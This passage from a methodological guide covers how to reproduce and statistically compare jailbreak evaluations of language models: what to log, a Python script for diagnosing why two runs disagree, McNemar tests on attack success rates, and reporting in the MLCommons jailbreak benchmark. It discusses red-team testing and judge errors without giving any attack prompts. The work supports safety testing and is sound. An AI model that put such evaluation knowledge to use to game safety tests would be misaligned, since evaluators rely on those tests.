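| Commit hashes | The developer changed the files under the same name |
| Template text | A converted copy of the model had a different template |
| Input token IDs | A second start marker, a missing assistant header, a new date or a truncated request |
| Generation settings | The checkpoint turned on sampling or a repetition penalty |
| Precision and attention code | A library upgrade changed a default |
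| Batch order | Editing the prompt list moved prompts into different batches |
| Seed | Two sampled runs used different random draws |
| GPU, driver and CUDA | The runs used different kernels |
| PyTorch and Transformers versions | An update corrected a mask or a cache |
| Container digest | A package that nobody thought to list had changed |
| Judge settings and input | The judge, not the model, caused the new verdict |
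| Raw replies and their token IDs | The judge mislabeled a reply, or the length limit cut it off |
| Verdict on each prompt | Changes in opposite directions cancelled out in the ASR |

*AdversariaLLM* saves its results in a similar JSON format. Each file contains the model, dataset and attack configuration and a list of runs. A run contains the original prompt and a list of steps, and each step stores the replies, loss, token IDs and compute figures. An attack on embeddings has no token IDs, so the file stores the embeddings instead. The file groups scores by judge, so a tester can add a second judge's labels without regenerating the replies.

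The published format lists no separate fields for the GPU, driver or library versions. A tester who uses the toolbox should save these details with the run's record, since the toolbox's developers warn that results can vary slightly between machines.

The judge's full input needs recording because the model's reply is only part of it. In *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of attacks and defences, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that HarmBench's classifier could label the same reply differently when the description of the harmful behaviour changed. Their test platform logs the prompts, replies, verdicts, settings, query counts and times of every run.

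### Finding out why two runs disagree

The comparison should follow the order of the test itself, because an early difference can cause all the later ones:

1. Compare the input token IDs. If they differ, the template, the tokenizer or the prompt list has changed, and the replies can't be compared until that is fixed.
2. Compare the two run files line by line. Restore each setting that differs, one at a time, and rerun a few affected prompts.
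3. Compare the logits for the first reply token. If these are identical but the tokens differ, look for a decoding setting such as a repetition penalty. Otherwise, the pattern of the changes points to the cause, as in the upgrade test described earlier.
4. Find the first reply token that differs and check how far it led the runner-up in each run. Rounding can explain the change only if the lead was small.
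5. Compare the verdicts on identical replies. Any that differ come from the judge.

The first step does not detect tokens that an inference engine adds itself, such as the extra start marker Ollama added, because the script's saved IDs would still match in both runs. Many engines report how many prompt tokens they processed, and a count of 43 for a 42-token prompt would reveal the extra one.

This script carries out steps 1, 4 and 5 on two files of prompt entries:

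```python
import json
from collections import Counter

LIMIT = 0.5   # twice the largest logit change from ordinary rounding

def load(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return {r["prompt_id"]: r for r in map(json.loads, f)}

run_a, run_b = load("run_a.jsonl"), load("run_b.jsonl")
assert run_a.keys() == run_b.keys()
table = Counter()

for k, a in run_a.items():
    b = run_b[k]
    pairs = zip(a["reply_ids"], b["reply_ids"])
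    i = next((i for i, (x, y) in enumerate(pairs) if x != y), None)
    if a["input_ids"] != b["input_ids"]:
        found = "different input"
    elif a["reply_ids"] == b["reply_ids"]:
        found = "same reply"
    elif i is None:
        found = "one reply cut short"
    else:
        leads = [r["top_two"][i][0] - r["top_two"][i][1] for r in (a, b)]
        found = "near-tie" if max(leads) <= LIMIT else "wide gap"
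    table[found, a["verdict"] != b["verdict"]] += 1

for (found, changed), n in sorted(table.items()):
    print(found, "| verdict changed:", changed, "|", n)
```

Suppose a second run, B, repeats the example on what should be the same setup, and the script finds:

| Finding | Same verdict | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same reply | 28 | 2 |
| Replies diverge at a near-tie | 59 | 6 |
| Replies diverge at a wide gap | 3 | 2 |

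Ten verdicts changed. The judge caused two of them, and rounding probably caused six. Ordinary rounding shouldn't reverse a wide gap, so the tester can check what the five prompts with wide gaps have in common. If all five are longer than the model's sliding window, for example, the attention mask is a likely cause. If they were all in one batch, the padding may be wrong.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* uses a few measures to summarize the differences across a larger set of runs. One divides the position of the first different token by the length of the longer reply. Two replies of 200 and 180 tokens that diverge at token 45 score 45/200, or 0.225, and identical replies score 1. Another measures the typical change in the top token's log probability before the replies diverge. A change of 0.1 alters the probability by about 10%. Most engines differed from Transformers by less than 0.01 on this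 measure, but those tests used FP16, and BF16 would give larger values.

### Is the difference in ASR larger than chance?

In the example, run A had 20 successful attacks and run B had 24:

| | Success in B | No success in B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in A | 17 | 3 |
| No success in A | 7 | 73 |

The runs disagree on 10% of the prompts, and the ASR rises by 4 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would explain. It uses only the ten prompts whose verdict changed, because the other 90 contain no information about a difference between the runs.

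If a change were equally likely in either direction, the ten changes would behave like ten tosses of a fair coin. The probability of three or fewer heads is

(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1,024 = 17.2%

Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives p = 0.34. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, calculates the same test with a function from the SciPy library, which also provides the Wilson interval:

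```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

print(binomtest(3, 3 + 7, 0.5).pvalue)                    # 0.34
print(binomtest(20, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson"))  # 13% to 29%
print(binomtest(24, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson"))  # 17% to 33%
```

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an older approximation, which gives almost the same result here. The statistic is (|3 − 7| − 1)² / 10 = 0.9, which also gives p = 0.34.

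*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided form of the test to check whether a faster version of a model has lost accuracy. In the example, a one-sided test for a rise in ASR gives p = 0.17. This p-value is valid only if the tester decided before the run to look for a rise and ignore a fall.

A p-value of 0.34 means that if both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The runs therefore provide little evidence that the second setup has a higher ASR, but they don't show that the two ASRs are the same. Newcombe's method for paired results gives a 95% confidence interval of −3 to +11 percentage points for the change, so a substantial increase is still possible.

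With only ten changed verdicts, the test can detect only a very uneven split. A split of two and eight gives p = 0.11, and one and nine gives p = 0.02, so the ASR would have to move by at least 8 points for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a comparison of two hosted models on incomplete German texts gave p = 0.39, but the interval for the difference in accuracy extended 25 points either way.

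The overlap between the two Wilson intervals isn't a test of the difference between the runs, because each interval is calculated from one run alone. If run B had succeeded on all of A's 20 prompts and 8 more, its interval would be 20 to 37%, which still overlaps A's interval of 13 to 29%. McNemar's test would give p = 0.008, because all eight changes would be in the same direction.

The 10% disagreement between the example runs suggests a fault, even though the ASR didn't change significantly. Both runs were greedy and used the same setup, and when Zhang and colleagues repeated greedy runs, at most 4.3% of verdicts changed. At that rate, ten or more changes in 100 prompts would occur only about 1% of the time. If the runs had sampled replies at temperature 1, ten changes would be normal, since roughly 8 to 15% of verdicts differ between two such runs.

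If each prompt has several sampled replies, the tester shouldn't treat them all as separate observations, because 100 replies to one prompt show little about other prompts. Hong and colleagues account for related results by resampling whole prompts. They draw 100 prompt IDs at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result with all the labels for those prompts. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

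The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes another method in its report AI 800-3. The method fits a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and how much each source of variation contributes to the result. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST found that this method measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't fit such a model.

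### Setting a tolerance before the comparison

A team should decide how much two results can differ and still count as "the same" before it sees them, because afterwards it can always choose a limit that fits. It should first run the original setup several times and measure how many verdicts normally change. It can then set one limit for the number of changed verdicts and another for the shift in ASR.

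If the repeat runs change 3% of verdicts, more than seven changes in 100 prompts would occur by chance in only about 1% of comparisons. Seven is therefore a reasonable limit, which the example would exceed.

The limit on the ASR should apply to the whole confidence interval. If the team allows a shift of 5 points in either direction, the interval for the change has to lie between −5 and +5. The example's interval reaches +11, so it fails this check too. When the two observed ASRs are equal, the number of prompts needed is roughly

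n = d × (1.96 / m)²

where d is the share of verdicts that change and m is the allowed shift. If 10% of verdicts change, a margin of 5 points needs about 154 prompts and a margin of 2 points needs about 960. A test of 100 prompts therefore can't confirm a match within 5 points when 10% of the verdicts change, even if both runs give exactly the same ASR. Reducing the number of flips helps as much as adding prompts. If only 3% of verdicts change, a margin of 2 points needs about 290.

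### What published papers include

Few papers provide everything in the example record. *The Silent Hyperparameter* surveyed more than 35,000 papers published from 2023 to 2025 at five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 9,018 papers whose authors ran open-weight text models.

| What the survey found | Papers | Share of the 9,018 |
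|---|---|---|
| A link to code or a project page | 6,761 | 75% |
| A direct link to a GitHub repository | 6,098 | 68% |
| A repository that contains source code | 5,638 | 63% |
| A file that specifies the software environment | 3,860 | 43% |

The survey reports that about 63% of accessible repositories specify an environment. That is 3,860 of 6,098, but the total includes 460 repositories that were deleted, were empty or contained only documentation. Among repositories with source code, the share is 68%. The survey didn't cover the 663 links that led elsewhere, so the number of papers that specify an environment may be somewhat higher.

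Of the 2,257 papers without a link, 820 named the inference engine in the text, as did 180 of the 460 with an unusable repository. The remaining 1,717 papers, or 19% of the total, provided neither usable code nor the engine's name, so readers can't tell whether the replies came from Transformers, vLLM or another program.

An environment file isn't a full record either, because it doesn't normally include the GPU, the batches or the judge. The survey also counted files that list the required packages without version numbers. The share of papers another team could repeat closely is therefore probably well below 43%. The survey covers all kinds of research with local models, so reporting may be better or worse in safety tests.

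### Current reporting standards

*The Silent Hyperparameter* lists details that researchers should report when they run a model themselves. In October 2026, MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, published a safety test with its own rules about what to record and release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then disguised by various attacks.

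| Item | Advice in *The Silent Hyperparameter* | Practice in the MLCommons benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Report the exact files and precision | Publishes model names and records identifiers |
| Software | Report the engine and version; release a container or pinned package list where possible | Records software versions |
| Hardware | Report it | Not on the list of recorded items |
| Decoding and template | Report both | Records both |
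| Judge | No specific advice | Publishes the scoring rules and error rates; withholds the judge models, prompts and thresholds |
| Results | Release the score for every sample | Publishes overall results for each model; keeps individual replies and verdicts for authorized reviewers |

*The Silent Hyperparameter* also advises researchers to choose the engine before seeing any results, since picking one afterwards could improve a score. They should report the variation between repeat runs separately from the difference between engines, because more repetitions reduce only the first.

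Maple and colleagues chose ten models from the catalogue of Together AI, a hosting company, but lost two when the company changed its service. Exact model identifiers also matter. One attack in the benchmark used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and the team discovered only after the test that one of the eight remaining models was that same checkpoint under another name. This may have made that model look more vulnerable. The next version of the benchmark will compare checkpoints instead of names.

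The benchmark comes with published error rates for its judge, which few studies provide, but the rates are hard to apply. On replies that people had labeled, the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. In the benchmark, it flagged 18.65% of replies to disguised requests. If its error rates were the same there, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of those replies, even if all of them were harmless. The labeled replies must therefore have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark, and the judge's error rate on the benchmark is unknown.

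MLCommons is withholding each model's results by type of harm until it can publish them with margins of error. Each type has only 24 requests, and a margin based on sampling alone would not account for the judge's mistakes.

The group also keeps its attack prompts private, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models on the test. A team that can't publish harmful text can still follow the advice to release a score for every sample by publishing the verdict on each prompt, with an ID and a hash of the prompt and the reply. Readers can then repeat the paired tests, and a reviewer with access to the text can check it against the hashes. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* released the individual scores for all 19 of its models, so anyone can recalculate its results without a GPU.

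Government guidance mostly covers other kinds of tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. A comment from Princeton University quotes the draft as focusing on what models can do, although it adds that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing and, by name, automated refusal tests. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results.
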